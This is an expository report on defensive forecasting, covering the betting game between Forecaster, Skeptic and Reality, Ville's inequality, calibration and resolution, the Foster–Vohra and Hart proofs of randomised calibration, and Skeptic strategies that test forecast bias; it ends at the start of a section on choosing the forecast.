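# Defensive forecasting: building probability forecasts that satisfy a chosen law of probability

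## Forecasting as a betting game

Defensive forecasting is a method of making probability forecasts one at a time so that they pass a chosen statistical test whatever the outcomes are. It belongs to probability theory and to online learning, the study of algorithms that predict each item of a sequence before seeing it. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer named the method and gave it its general form in *Defensive Forecasting*.

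Suppose a forecaster states a probability of rain every morning and learns every evening whether it rained. A defensive forecaster chooses each probability by studying the record of past forecasts and outcomes rather than the atmosphere. Suppose it rained on 75% of the days with forecasts near 60%, but on only 70% of the days with forecasts near 80%. The forecasts have been too low at the first level and too high at the second, so the errors balance somewhere in between, and the forecaster announces that value for today. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the approach as correcting past mistakes. The method needs no theory of the weather, and its guarantees hold for any sequence of rainy and dry days.

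Defensive forecasting is based on a game in which a gambler bets against the forecasts, and the forecaster chooses each probability so that the gambler cannot profit. The method is called "defensive" because the forecaster defends against the gambler.

### The three players

The game has three players. Forecaster states probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality produces the outcomes. Skeptic starts with capital $K_0 = 1$, and round $n$ (one day, in the rain example) runs as follows.

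1. Reality announces the object $x_n$, meaning whatever side information is available before the forecast, such as the morning's air pressure.
2. Forecaster announces a probability $p_n$ between 0 and 1.
3. Skeptic announces a stake $s_n$, which may be any real number, positive or negative.
4. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.
5. Skeptic's capital changes to

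$$K_n = K_{n-1} + s_n\,(y_n - p_n).$$

The last line describes a purchase of tickets. Each ticket costs $p_n$ and pays 1 if it rains, and Skeptic buys $s_n$ of them. He gains $s_n(1-p_n)$ if it rains and loses $s_n p_n$ if it doesn't. The stake is larger than the amount at risk, so Shafer (2006), in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability*, calls $s_n$ the total stakes. For example, at a forecast of 0.5, Skeptic risks only 0.50 of his own money on a stake of 1 on rain. If $s_n$ is negative, he sells tickets, which is a bet on dry weather.

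Skeptic's one constraint is that his capital must never fall below zero, however the others play. On a round with forecast $p$ and current capital $K$, his stake must therefore lie between $-K/(1-p)$ and $K/p$. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, explain that without some such floor, Skeptic could recoup every loss by borrowing more and betting more. A gambler with unlimited credit who doubles the bet after each loss eventually comes out ahead even at fair odds, so his profit would give no information about the odds.

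### Why a growing capital counts against the forecasts

Skeptic buys at Forecaster's own prices. If rain really has probability $p$, his expected gain on a round is

$$p \cdot s(1-p) - (1-p)\cdot s p = 0,$$

whatever stake he chooses. No scheme for varying the stakes changes this, since he must fix each one before the outcome. So a Skeptic who multiplies his money many times over, without ever risking debt, has either been very lucky or found something wrong with the prices. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, read the size of his capital directly as the amount of evidence against Forecaster.

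Suppose Forecaster says 0.5 every day, and Skeptic suspects that rain is more common than that. Skeptic starts with capital 1 and stakes half his current capital on rain each day. A wet day multiplies his capital by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.75. After ten wet days in a row, he holds $1.25^{10}$, or about 9.3. If five of the ten days are dry, in any order, he holds about 0.72. If 70 of 100 days are wet, his capital grows more slowly than in the all-wet run but still reaches about 1,085.

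Ville's inequality lets us judge how impressive 9.3 is. If the forecasts are the true conditional probabilities, each computed given everything that has happened so far, then the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches a level $C$ is at most $1/C$. To prove this, suppose Skeptic stops betting as soon as he reaches $C$, and let $q$ be the probability that he gets there within $N$ rounds. Every bet has expected gain zero, so his expected capital after $N$ rounds is still 1. He holds at least $C$ if he reached it and at least zero otherwise, so $qC \le 1$. Since this is true for every $N$, it is true without a time limit. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the result in 1939. Joseph Doob later made the theory of such capital processes, called martingales, part of mainstream probability, and some authors name the inequality after him.

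A capital of 9.3 is thus something that honest forecasts would allow with probability at most 0.11. That is suggestive and no more.

Because of the word "ever", Skeptic may watch his capital, stop when it is highest and still quote the bound. An ordinary significance test with a sample size fixed in advance doesn't allow this, though researchers often do it. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results. They also point out that the evidence can shrink again, because a gambler may lose his earlier winnings.

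### Turning an improbable event into a bet

The usual way to test a probability distribution is to pick in advance an event that it makes very unlikely and to reject the distribution if the event happens. Testing by betting is at least as general. Ville's theorem, the converse of his inequality, guarantees that for any event of probability less than $\epsilon$, Skeptic has a strategy that never risks debt and raises his capital above $1/\epsilon$ whenever the event happens.

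For an event $E$ that depends on a fixed number of rounds, the strategy is easy to write down. Skeptic bets so that his capital after $n$ rounds equals

$$K_n = \frac{P(E \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}{P(E)}.$$

This capital starts at 1, never goes negative, and ends at $1/P(E)$ if $E$ happens and at 0 otherwise. He can always achieve it, because the probability of $E$ this morning is the average of its two possible values this evening, weighted by the chances of rain and no rain. The stake he needs is the difference between his two possible evening capitals.

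If the forecast is again 0.5 every day, the event $E$ that at least nine of the next ten days are wet has probability 11/1024. A wet first day should bring Skeptic's capital to 20/11 and a dry one to 2/11, so his first stake is 18/11, or about 1.64. If he continues in this way and nine or ten of the days are wet, he finishes with 1024/11, or about 93. After ten wet days, this is ten times the 9.3 from the cruder strategy, but two dry days would leave him with nothing, while the cruder bettor would still have money to bet. Which strategy is better depends on how Skeptic expects the forecasts to fail.

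For an event of probability zero, a single betting strategy can make the capital grow without limit whenever the event happens. According to *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022), this result gives a concrete meaning to the otherwise abstract notion of probability zero.

Ville was arguing against Richard von Mises, who in 1919 had proposed to define a random sequence by its frequencies alone. Von Mises required that the proportion of 1s settle to a limit, and to the same limit in every subsequence that a rule could pick out by looking only at earlier terms. Ville's counterexample, which Shafer translated in *A Counterexample to Richard von Mises's Theory of Collectives* (2005), works for any countable list of such rules. It is a sequence that meets von Mises's requirement for every rule on the list, but whose running proportion of 1s never drops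 below its limit. In genuine coin tosses, the proportion would repeatedly cross the limit. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen recount in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* that a gambler who can vary the size of his bets can get rich on Ville's sequence, even though it passes every frequency check.

Betting also doesn't require a complete probability distribution. To compute the probability of an event over ten days, one has to know what Forecaster would have forecast after every possible sequence of weather. The capital $K_n$ uses no forecasts except those Forecaster actually made. Skeptic can therefore test the forecasts even if Forecaster makes them up day by day, using any new information or idea.

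A law of probability can therefore be defined without reference to true probabilities. A game-theoretic law is a property of the forecasts and outcomes for which Skeptic has a strategy that never puts him in debt and makes him rich if the property fails. Shafer gives a version of the law of large numbers in this form. It implies that over 2,000 tosses of a fair coin, Skeptic can guarantee that either the proportion of heads lies between 45% and 55% or he multiplies his capital by at least 20. Defensive forecasting takes such a strategy as given and looks for forecasts against which it earns nothing.

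### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is one of the two properties most often tested. Forecasts are well calibrated if, among the rounds with forecasts near any given value $p$, the event occurs in a fraction near $p$, provided there are enough such rounds to judge. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which Forecaster gave a probability of about 30%.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose it rains on every day of low pressure and on no day of high pressure, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A forecaster who ignores the barometer and says 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated. Skeptic, who can also read the barometer, stakes half his capital on rain when the pressure is low and the same amount against rain when it is high. He gains 25% a day and after thirty days has multiplied his money by about 800.

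The forecaster here lacks resolution. In *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk (2006) defines resolution as being unbiased on rounds with similar objects. For example, the average forecast on low-pressure days should be close to the actual frequency of rain on those days, and likewise for high-pressure days. The algorithms are designed to achieve a stronger property that combines resolution with calibration and requires forecasts to be unbiased on rounds where the object and the forecast are both close to given values.

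Meteorologists use "resolution" differently. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by specialists in checking weather forecasts, defines it as the ability to sort events into groups with different frequencies, and adds that a forecast can have it even when it is wrong. In the climate just described, a forecaster who says 10% on every low-pressure day and 90% on every high-pressure day separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. These forecasts have perfect resolution in the meteorologists' sense but very poor resolution in Vovk's. Conversely, a forecaster with no barometer or other useful object to go on might say 0.5 every day in a place where it rains half the time. Those forecasts pass Vovk's test, though they don't separate wet days from dry ones at all.

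Zhu and Ebert, writing for meteorologists, define resolution as one term of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over rounds. This term measures how far the frequency of the event at each forecast level lies from its overall frequency. Another term measures calibration, which they call reliability. Relabelling the forecasts afterwards can repair the calibration term but cannot improve the resolution term. The two senses of resolution are related when the objects help predict the event. For example, if rain is far more frequent on low-pressure days than on high-pressure days, and forecasts must be unbiased on each kind of day separately, then the average forecast must also differ between them. Vovk and colleagues at first avoided the word "resolution" because of its older associations, but Vovk later adopted it, and this report uses it in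 his sense from here on.

### Outcomes without assumptions

The rules don't restrict how Reality chooses outcomes. An adversarial sequence is a sequence of outcomes about which we assume nothing. The outcomes may follow a fixed probability law, drift, or respond to the forecasts. Reality moves last in each round, so she can look at $p_n$ before choosing $y_n$.

Vovk and Shafer defend the assumption of a hostile Reality as a worst case. A guarantee that holds against an opponent trying to break it also holds for outcomes that forecasts don't affect, such as rain, so it doesn't require independent days or a stable climate. Some outcomes do respond to forecasts, as when drivers avoid a road because someone predicted a jam on it.

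Recent work in learning theory calls Reality "the adversary" and distinguishes adversaries by how much they may see. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) includes the weak, "oblivious" kind, who fixes the entire sequence of outcomes before play begins. In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026), the adversary knows the history of the game but chooses each outcome without seeing the current forecast. In the game described above, Reality sees both the history and the current forecast before choosing the outcome.

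The game gives Forecaster's opponents so much freedom that he needs some concession. Suppose Reality sends rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Skeptic can bet on rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and against it otherwise, risking just enough at Forecaster's odds to win an amount equal to his current capital. Vovk and Shafer show that Skeptic can then double his capital on every round, whatever Forecaster says. Forecaster can avoid this if a random draw hides his exact forecast, or if Skeptic's stake must vary continuously with the forecast and Skeptic must reveal how it will vary before Forecaster moves. Both concessions appear in the main steps that led to the method. For papers that circulated before publication, the earlier date comes from the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*.

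- 1939: Ville published the theorem that turns events of small probability into betting strategies, having announced the probability-zero case in 1936.
- 1976: Leonid Levin, of Andrei Kolmogorov's school in Moscow, worked with continuous tests of randomness and with a "neutral measure", a probability distribution that no sequence of outcomes can discredit.
- 1985: David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that every rule for announcing definite probabilities loses its calibration on some sequence, an argument that Vovk and Shafer trace back to Hilary Putnam in 1963.
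- 1998: Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can achieve calibration on any sequence.
- 2003–2005: Vovk and Shafer extended the randomised result from calibration to any betting strategy that Skeptic announces in advance.
- 2004: Sham Kakade and Dean Foster rediscovered the route through continuity, with guarantees that hold in the limit of infinitely many rounds.
- 2004–2005: Vovk and colleagues proved that Forecaster, without randomising, can stop any continuous strategy from ever increasing Skeptic's capital, a theorem that Vovk credits to Takemura.

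## Why Foster and Vohra's calibrated forecaster randomises

Suppose Forecaster follows a definite rule, so that the record of past days determines today's forecast $p_n$. Reality knows the rule and can work out $p_n$ in advance. She makes it rain if $p_n$ is below 0.5 and keeps the day dry otherwise. On the days when Forecaster announces a given $p$ below 0.5, the frequency of rain is 1, which differs from the forecast by $1-p$, more than 0.5. On the days when he announces a given $p$ of 0.5 or more, the frequency is 0, which differs from the forecast by $p$, at least 0.5. Forecaster can't fix this by learning from past days, because Reality responds to each new forecast in the same way.

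Laplace's rule of succession forecasts $(k+1)/(n+1)$ on day $n$ if $k$ of the earlier days were wet. When Reality plays against this rule, the forecasts run 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, ... and the weather alternates between dry and wet. Another forecaster could predict that pattern perfectly, but Reality would produce a different sequence against that forecaster. Laplace's forecasts look good over all days together, because they average close to 0.5 and half the days are wet. They fail only under a test that separates a forecast of 0.5 from one of 0.499. Defensive forecasting gives up that sharp test, whereas *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) keeps it and lets Forecaster randomise.

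Dawid published the sequence in 1985, in a comment on Oakes's paper *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Oakes was writing about Bayesian forecasters, who begin with a probability distribution over all possible sequences (the prior) and announce its conditional probabilities day by day. Dawid had proved in 1982 that such a forecaster gives probability zero to the sequences on which he would be miscalibrated (recounted in Foster and Vohra's *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, 1997). Oakes showed that such sequences nonetheless exist for every prior. Putnam had made a similar argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. For any computable method of learning from experience, he could construct a regularity that the method never learns. Putnam was not writing about calibration, and Vovk and Shafer cite Dawid's comment for the connection.

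### The theorem

Foster and Vohra circulated the paper in 1991 as a technical report of the University of Chicago's business school, seven years before *Biometrika* published it. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected it without review because the result "cannot be true".

Forecaster picks each forecast from a finite grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Each round runs as follows.

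1. Forecaster chooses a probability distribution over the grid, using the record so far.
2. Reality chooses $y_n$. She may know Forecaster's rule and all past forecasts and outcomes, but she doesn't know the forecast he is about to draw.
3. Forecaster draws $p_n$ from his distribution, and both players see $p_n$ and $y_n$.

In the abstract of the 1998 paper, Reality fixes her whole sequence at the start. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) states a version in which she may respond to earlier draws, and this has become the usual model. In *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), for example, the opponent sees everything Forecaster does except the randomisation.

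Let $N_T(p)$ be the number of the first $T$ rounds with forecast $p$, and let $r_T(p)$ be the fraction of those rounds on which it rained. The calibration score is

$$C_T=\sum_{p}\frac{N_T(p)}{T}\,\bigl(r_T(p)-p\bigr)^2 ,$$

which is the calibration term of the Brier score. Each level counts in proportion to its use, so a level that Forecaster tried twice can't spoil the result. Foster and Vohra proved that Forecaster has a randomised rule with the following property: for every strategy of Reality and every $\epsilon>0$, the probability that $C_T<\epsilon$ tends to one as $T$ grows.

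The probability in this statement comes only from Forecaster's own random draws, not from any assumed distribution for the weather. Whatever the weather, unlucky draws can give Forecaster a bad score, but the chance of this shrinks to zero as the number of forecasts grows.

To bring the score to zero, Forecaster must refine his grid as he goes along. If each day has an independent 25% chance of rain and the grid has steps of 0.1, every forecast he can make is off by at least 0.05. The theorem therefore guarantees only a small score on a fixed grid, though a finer grid makes the guaranteed score smaller.

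Randomising works only if Reality acts before seeing the day's draw. Otherwise she can play Dawid's sequence against the draw itself, and the average distance between forecasts and frequencies stays at 50% or more. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) calls forecasts revealed before Reality acts "leaky forecasts". A weather forecaster can still safely publish his draw in the morning, since the forecast doesn't affect the rain.

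Foster and Vohra borrow an explanation from the statistician Mark Schervish for why randomising makes such a difference. Reality can easily make one forecaster look bad, but it is harder to do this to many different forecasters at once. A randomising Forecaster is in effect many deterministic forecasters, and Reality must choose the weather before learning which of them she is facing.

### Foster and Vohra's construction

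Their own proof works through regret. In general, regret compares a forecaster with a competitor, and here the competitor is Forecaster himself with one of his forecasts replaced by another. Write the grid as $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and let $w_{i,n}$ be the probability with which he announces $a_i$ on round $n$. The regret for not having said $a_j$ in place of $a_i$ is

$$R_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{n=1}^{T} w_{i,n}\bigl[(y_n-a_i)^2-(y_n-a_j)^2\bigr]\Bigr).$$

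For example, if it has rained on most of the days when he gave weight to 0.4, his regret for not having said 0.6 is positive.

On each new round, Forecaster chooses weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that balance the regrets:

$$w_i\sum_j R_{ij}=\sum_j w_j R_{ji}\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

The forecaster chooses its forecast at random, with probabilities that balance regret. If regret flows like a fluid from each forecast to the ones that would have been better, these probabilities make the amount leaving each forecast equal the amount arriving. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that such probabilities exist, and the hardest part of computing them is inverting a matrix.

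Suppose the grid has only two values, 0.4 and 0.6, and it has rained too often after 0.4 and too seldom after 0.6, as on Dawid's sequence. Say the regret for saying 0.4 instead of 0.6 is 2, and the regret for saying 0.6 instead of 0.4 is 1. The balance condition is then $2w_{0.4}=w_{0.6}$, so Forecaster says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.6 with probability 2/3. If it rains, the regrets become 2.067 and 0.867. If it stays dry, they become 1.933 and 1.133. Reality's choice of weather decides which regret grows, but the sum of their squares rises from 5 to 5.022 either way.

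On any grid, the balance condition likewise cancels the main part of the change in the sum of squared regrets, whatever the outcome, so the sum increases by at most $m$ per round. After $T$ rounds, no single regret exceeds $\sqrt{mT}$, and this bound divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. (Foster and Vohra state the slightly looser bound $\sqrt{2mT}$.)

It remains to get from small regret to calibration. Suppose Forecaster announced $a_i$ on $N$ days and it rained on a fraction $r$ of them. If he had said $b$ on those days, his total squared error would have been lower by

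$$N\bigl[(r-a_i)^2-(r-b)^2\bigr].$$

According to *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring* (2010), Sorin used a general form of this identity to simplify the original proof. Let $b$ be the grid value nearest to $r$. The second square is then tiny, so a large gap between $a_i$ and $r$ would mean a large regret, which the choice of weights prevents. The regrets are computed from the weights and the score from the actual draws, but the difference is chance error, which averages out over many rounds. The remaining score is about the square of half the grid spacing.

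*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a simpler rule that also works. The forecasts are the midpoints of $m$ equal intervals. If the frequency of rain on the days with some midpoint as the forecast lies inside that midpoint's interval, Forecaster announces that midpoint. If no midpoint qualifies, he finds two neighbours such that it has rained too often on days with the lower forecast and too seldom on days with the upper one. Such a pair must exist, because the lowest forecast can only have been too low and the highest only too high, so the error changes sign somewhere between them. He then draws one of the two at random, giving each a probability proportional to the *other's* error, as in the example with 0.4 and 0.6.

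Foster says that he and Vohra had first found almost the same algorithm in 1991, but with a very long proof. The short proof relies on David Blackwell's theorem about games whose payoffs are vectors. The two candidates are neighbours on the grid, so the randomisation hides only the last digit of the forecast.

Although the draw hides little, the forecaster cannot replace it by announcing the average of the two forecasts. Mannor and Stoltz (2009) warn against this in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*. The average is a definite forecast, so it would be miscalibrated on Dawid's sequence.

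### Hart's minimax proof

Sergiu Hart found a much shorter argument in 1995, at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem. It relies on John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. He could always win if he knew what the other player would show, but neither heads nor tails wins against both choices. So a player can have a good reply to every opponent without having one move that is good against all of them. Von Neumann proved that randomising solves this problem in finite games. If a player has a reply with expected payoff at least $v$ to every mixed strategy of the opponent (a probability distribution over her possible plans), then he has a single mixed strategy with expected payoff at least $v$ against all of them. In matching pennies, the first player can win at least half the time against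 any mixture he knows, and he can win half the time against anyone by tossing his coin.

In Hart's game, Forecaster pays the average absolute error

$$A_T=\sum_{p}\frac{N_T(p)}{T}\,\bigl|r_T(p)-p\bigr| .$$

This is small exactly when $C_T$ is small, since $A_T^2\le C_T\le A_T$. The proof runs as follows.

1. Fix the number of rounds $T$ and let the forecasts be the midpoints of $m$ equal intervals. Both players now have finitely many plans.
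2. Suppose Forecaster knows Reality's mixed strategy. On each round he can compute $q_n$, the probability of rain given everything that has happened so far. He announces the nearest grid value, which is within $1/(2m)$ of $q_n$.
3. Rounding therefore adds at most $1/(2m)$ to $A_T$.
4. The rest of the error is luck. The daily surprises $y_n-q_n$ have mean zero and variance at most 1/4, and they are uncorrelated, so on $N$ days at one level they add up to about $\sqrt{N}/2$ at most. Over all $m$ levels, luck contributes no more than $\tfrac12\sqrt{m/T}$ to the expected value of $A_T$.
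5. If $T\ge m^3$, the contribution of luck is also at most $1/(2m)$, and the expected error is at most $1/m$.
6. Forecaster thus has a good reply to every mixed strategy of Reality. By the minimax theorem, he has one mixed strategy that keeps the expected error at or below $1/m$ against all of them.

Everything before the last step is routine. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated, apart from rounding and luck. The last step is surprising because he can do as well in expectation without knowing them. This guarantee holds even if Reality's plans depend on all earlier forecasts.

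The proof gives Forecaster no practical method. Even if his plan may depend only on past outcomes, there are $11^{1023}$ possible plans for ten rounds with eleven possible forecasts, and the minimax theorem shows only that some mixture of them works. Foster and Vohra acknowledged that Hart's proof was particularly simple but called the resulting scheme impractical.

Fudenberg and Levine's *An Easier Way to Calibrate* (1999) made the idea practical by splitting the long game into daily ones. Forecaster first makes each forecast on the grid a fixed number of times, $K$. From then on, he uses the record so far to solve a small minimax problem each day and plays its solution. The forecasts are approximately calibrated when $K$ is large. Vovk and Shafer's theorem for arbitrary betting strategies also applies the minimax theorem one round at a time.

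### Calibration on selected days

If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a forecast of 0.5 every day is calibrated. It is still calibrated if an inspector looks only at odd-numbered days, or only at even-numbered days. But an inspector who looks only at days that follow two dry days finds rain on every one.

Later work therefore required calibration on subsequences as well. An inspector uses a checking rule to decide, from the past, whether to include the coming day, and then compares forecasts with frequencies on the included days only. Fudenberg and Levine took a step towards this in a 1996 companion paper, in which Forecaster sorts observations into categories. Ehud Lehrer's *Any Inspection Is Manipulable* (2001) covers rules that depend on past outcomes. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) let the rules depend on today's forecast too, so an inspector can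 pick out, say, the days that follow two dry days and have a forecast between 0.4 and 0.5. They proved that for any countable list of outcome-based rules, combined with any countable division of the forecasts into intervals, one randomised Forecaster is calibrated on all the resulting subsequences, whatever the weather.

A countable list can include every rule that a computer could carry out. If the object in each round is the record of past outcomes, this kind of calibration is also a form of resolution, because the forecasts must be unbiased on rounds selected using both the object and the forecast. Vovk and Shafer later showed that the rules may also use earlier forecasts.

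### Limits and finite records

All of these theorems describe only what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so a forecaster could be badly wrong for a million days and still be calibrated in the limit. Vovk and Shafer credit this criticism to Schervish, who made it in the 1985 discussion of Oakes's paper, before Foster and Vohra proved their theorem. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) also describes Foster and Vohra's result as purely asymptotic.

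The objection that the theory doesn't cover finite records applies more to the theorem as stated than to the proofs, which give finite bounds. The regret bound $\sqrt{mT}$ holds at every finite $T$, and Hart's argument gives explicit numbers. To keep the expected error at or below 0.1, Forecaster needs at most 1,000 rounds. A more careful version of Hart's calculation reduces this to 760. The basic bound is 8,000 rounds for an error of 0.05, or about 22 years of daily forecasts, and a million rounds for 0.01. Later work has improved on this cubic rate.

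But these bounds apply to an average over Forecaster's draws, so the error on a single record can be larger. If the expected error is at most 0.1, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of the actual error reaching 0.5 is at most 1 in 5, and it may be far smaller. Hart's Forecaster must also know $T$ in advance to choose his grid. Mannor and Stoltz's forecaster avoids this problem by working in stages, each twice as long as the last and with a finer grid.

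Schervish's point is stronger against the results on countably many checking rules. On any date, infinitely many of the computable rules have not yet selected any days, so no finite record can show calibration on all of them.

### What frequencies miss

Vovk and Shafer raised a different objection, to the choice of test. Requiring calibration on ever more subsequences applies von Mises's idea of randomness to forecasting, and it has the same weakness that Ville's counterexample exposed. Suppose the proportion of 1s in Ville's sequence converges to 0.5 and Forecaster says 0.5 every day. He is calibrated on every subsequence that the listed rules pick out, but a Skeptic who varies his stakes can still become infinitely rich by betting against him.

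Forecaster has violated the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far chance fluctuations go. For independent days with probability 0.5, the number of wet days among the first $n$ keeps swinging above and below $n/2$. In the long run, the swings come arbitrarily close, in relative terms, to

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, n\ln\ln n}$$

on both sides, again and again, and they don't go beyond it by any fixed percentage. On Ville's sequence, where the running proportion never drops below 0.5, the downward swings never come. Calibration also permits errors in the other direction, since the average error must go to zero but may do so as slowly as it likes. After a million days the formula gives about 1,146 days, whereas a forecaster who is calibrated to within one percentage point may be off by 10,000.

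The objection is mathematically correct, but how much it matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who needs only the right long-run frequencies on certain kinds of day can check frequencies alone, and Vovk and Shafer concede that some readers may regard calibration as no less fundamental than betting. But anyone who wants the forecasts to behave like genuine probabilities needs more than frequency checks on subsequences, however many subsequences are checked.

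Vovk and Shafer replace the list of checking rules with a single betting strategy for Skeptic. They acknowledge that the technique is hardly new, since Hart, Fudenberg and Levine, and Sandroni and colleagues had already used the minimax theorem. Their approach differs in what it tests. A strategy that bets on selected days tests calibration on those days, and one that varies its stakes can also test the law of the iterated logarithm. Skeptic can test both properties at once by dividing his starting capital between the two strategies, because his total capital becomes infinite if either part does.

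## Turning a law of probability into a forecasting rule

When a betting strategy represents a law of probability, a forecaster can satisfy the law by always holding that strategy to zero profit. Vovk presented this idea as a recipe in a 2006 lecture. The forecaster chooses a property that the forecasts should have and finds a continuous strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the property fails. The forecaster then chooses each forecast so that the strategy earns nothing, and simplifies the resulting algorithm if necessary. The easiest property to start with is that the forecasts should be right on average.

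### A bet against forecasts that are too low

Suppose Skeptic suspects that the forecasts are too low on average. He picks a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 0.5, and on every round he stakes that fraction of his current capital on rain:

$$s_n=\epsilon K_{n-1}.$$

The gambler who staked half his capital on rain every day was playing this strategy with $\epsilon=0.5$. Each round multiplies Skeptic's capital by $1+\epsilon(y_n-p_n)$, so after $n$ rounds he holds

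$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\epsilon(y_i-p_i)\bigr).$$

Every factor is at least 1/2, so he never goes into debt.

Now suppose that his capital after $n$ rounds is at most $C$. The logarithms of the factors then add up to at most $\ln C$. Since $\ln(1+t)\ge t-t^2$ whenever $|t|\le 0.5$, and since $(y_i-p_i)^2\le 1$,

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)-\epsilon^2 n\le \ln C .$$

Dividing by $\epsilon n$ gives

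$$b_n\le\epsilon+\frac{\ln C}{\epsilon n},$$

where $b_n$ is the average bias, the amount by which the frequency of rain exceeds the average forecast. With $\epsilon=0.1$, $C=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the right side is about 0.105. So after 10,000 days, either the average bias is at most 0.105 or Skeptic has multiplied his money more than a hundredfold. If the bias is 0.15, the same inequality puts his capital at $e^{50}$ or more, which is about $5\times10^{21}$.

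Nearly all of the 0.105 is $\epsilon$, which a longer record doesn't reduce. A Skeptic who knows in advance that he will bet for 10,000 days can lower the bound to 0.043 by choosing $\epsilon$ near 0.021, which makes the two terms equal.

The strategy comes from *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, a chapter of Shafer and Vovk's (2001) book on game-theoretic probability. Vovk and colleagues trace the argument back to Ville's proof of one half of the law of the iterated logarithm.

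### Mixing strategies

To detect forecasts that are too high, Skeptic replaces $\epsilon$ with $-\epsilon$, which makes him bet against rain. To detect forecasts that are either too high or too low, he splits his starting capital equally between two accounts and plays one strategy with each. Each account starts with 0.5, so if his total is at most 100, neither has grown more than 200-fold. The bound therefore has $\ln 200$ in place of $\ln 100$, which raises it only from 0.1046 to 0.1053, and it now limits the bias in both directions.

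Mixing also lets Skeptic use many values of $\epsilon$ at once. Shafer and Vovk have him open an infinite series of accounts, with ever smaller shares of the capital and values of $\epsilon$. If the average bias does not tend to zero, at least one account grows without bound, and so does the total. Skeptic can also keep his gains by dividing his capital into many funds and no longer betting with a fund once it reaches a preset target. Either the average bias tends to zero or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich, which is the game-theoretic strong law of large numbers.

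For a forecast of 0.5 every day, Ville had already found a strategy with no $\epsilon$ to choose. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, gives the capital it produces after $n$ days, $r$ of them wet:

$$K_n=\frac{2^n\,r!\,(n-r)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

This is what Skeptic would hold if he spread his money evenly over all values of $\epsilon$ from $-2$ to 2, the widest range that avoids debt when the forecast is 0.5. If 70 of 100 days are wet, he finishes with about 427. The bettor who chose $\epsilon=0.5$ finishes with 1,085, and the best choice in hindsight, $\epsilon=0.8$, yields 3,745.

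Vovk and Shafer warn against mixing too many strategies. In principle, one Skeptic could combine every test that can be stated in a formal language, because such a language has only countably many sentences. The mixture's capital tends to infinity whenever one component's does, but more slowly, and infinite-horizon results don't show this delay. If Skeptic divides his capital equally among 1,000 strategies and only one succeeds, that one must grow 100,000-fold before his total capital reaches 100 times its starting value.

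The size of this effect varies with the length of the record. For a bias that persists over 10,000 days, the bound with $\epsilon=0.1$ rises only from 0.105 to 0.112, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies. Over 100 days, the bound is about 1.25, which rules nothing out because no bias can exceed 1.

Shafer compares defensive forecasting, which averages several gamblers, with Bayesian methods and the learning theory of "expert advice", which average several forecasters.

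### From average bias to calibration

So far, the stake doesn't depend on today's forecast, so Skeptic cannot test whether forecasts near 0.3 in particular are right. Vovk and colleagues give him a test function $I(p)$, which weights each round according to its forecast. It equals 1 at a chosen level $p^*$ and falls continuously to 0 a short distance away on either side. Skeptic now stakes

$$s_n=\epsilon\, I(p_n)\,K_{n-1}.$$

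The earlier derivation goes through almost unchanged. Since $I$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than $I$ itself, and the result is

$$\frac{\sum_i I(p_i)(y_i-p_i)}{\sum_i I(p_i)}\le\frac{\ln C}{\epsilon\sum_i I(p_i)}+\epsilon .$$

The left side is the average bias on days with forecasts near $p^*$. The sum $\sum_i I(p_i)$ counts those days, but a day whose forecast is towards the edge of the range counts as a fraction. This sum takes the place of $n$, so the bound is weak when Forecaster seldom gives forecasts near $p^*$.

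To test calibration at every level, Skeptic can use 21 triangular test functions, centred at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1, each falling to zero at a distance of 0.05 from its centre. He needs 42 accounts, two per function, to cover both directions of error.

He also lets the test function depend on the objects, and writes it $I(p,x)$. For example, a function that is positive only when the pressure is low and the forecast is near 0.5 would expose a forecaster who ignores the barometer and always says 0.5. The test function must vary continuously with $p$ but need not vary continuously with $x$, because Forecaster already knows $x$ when he chooses $p$.

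### Choosing the forecast

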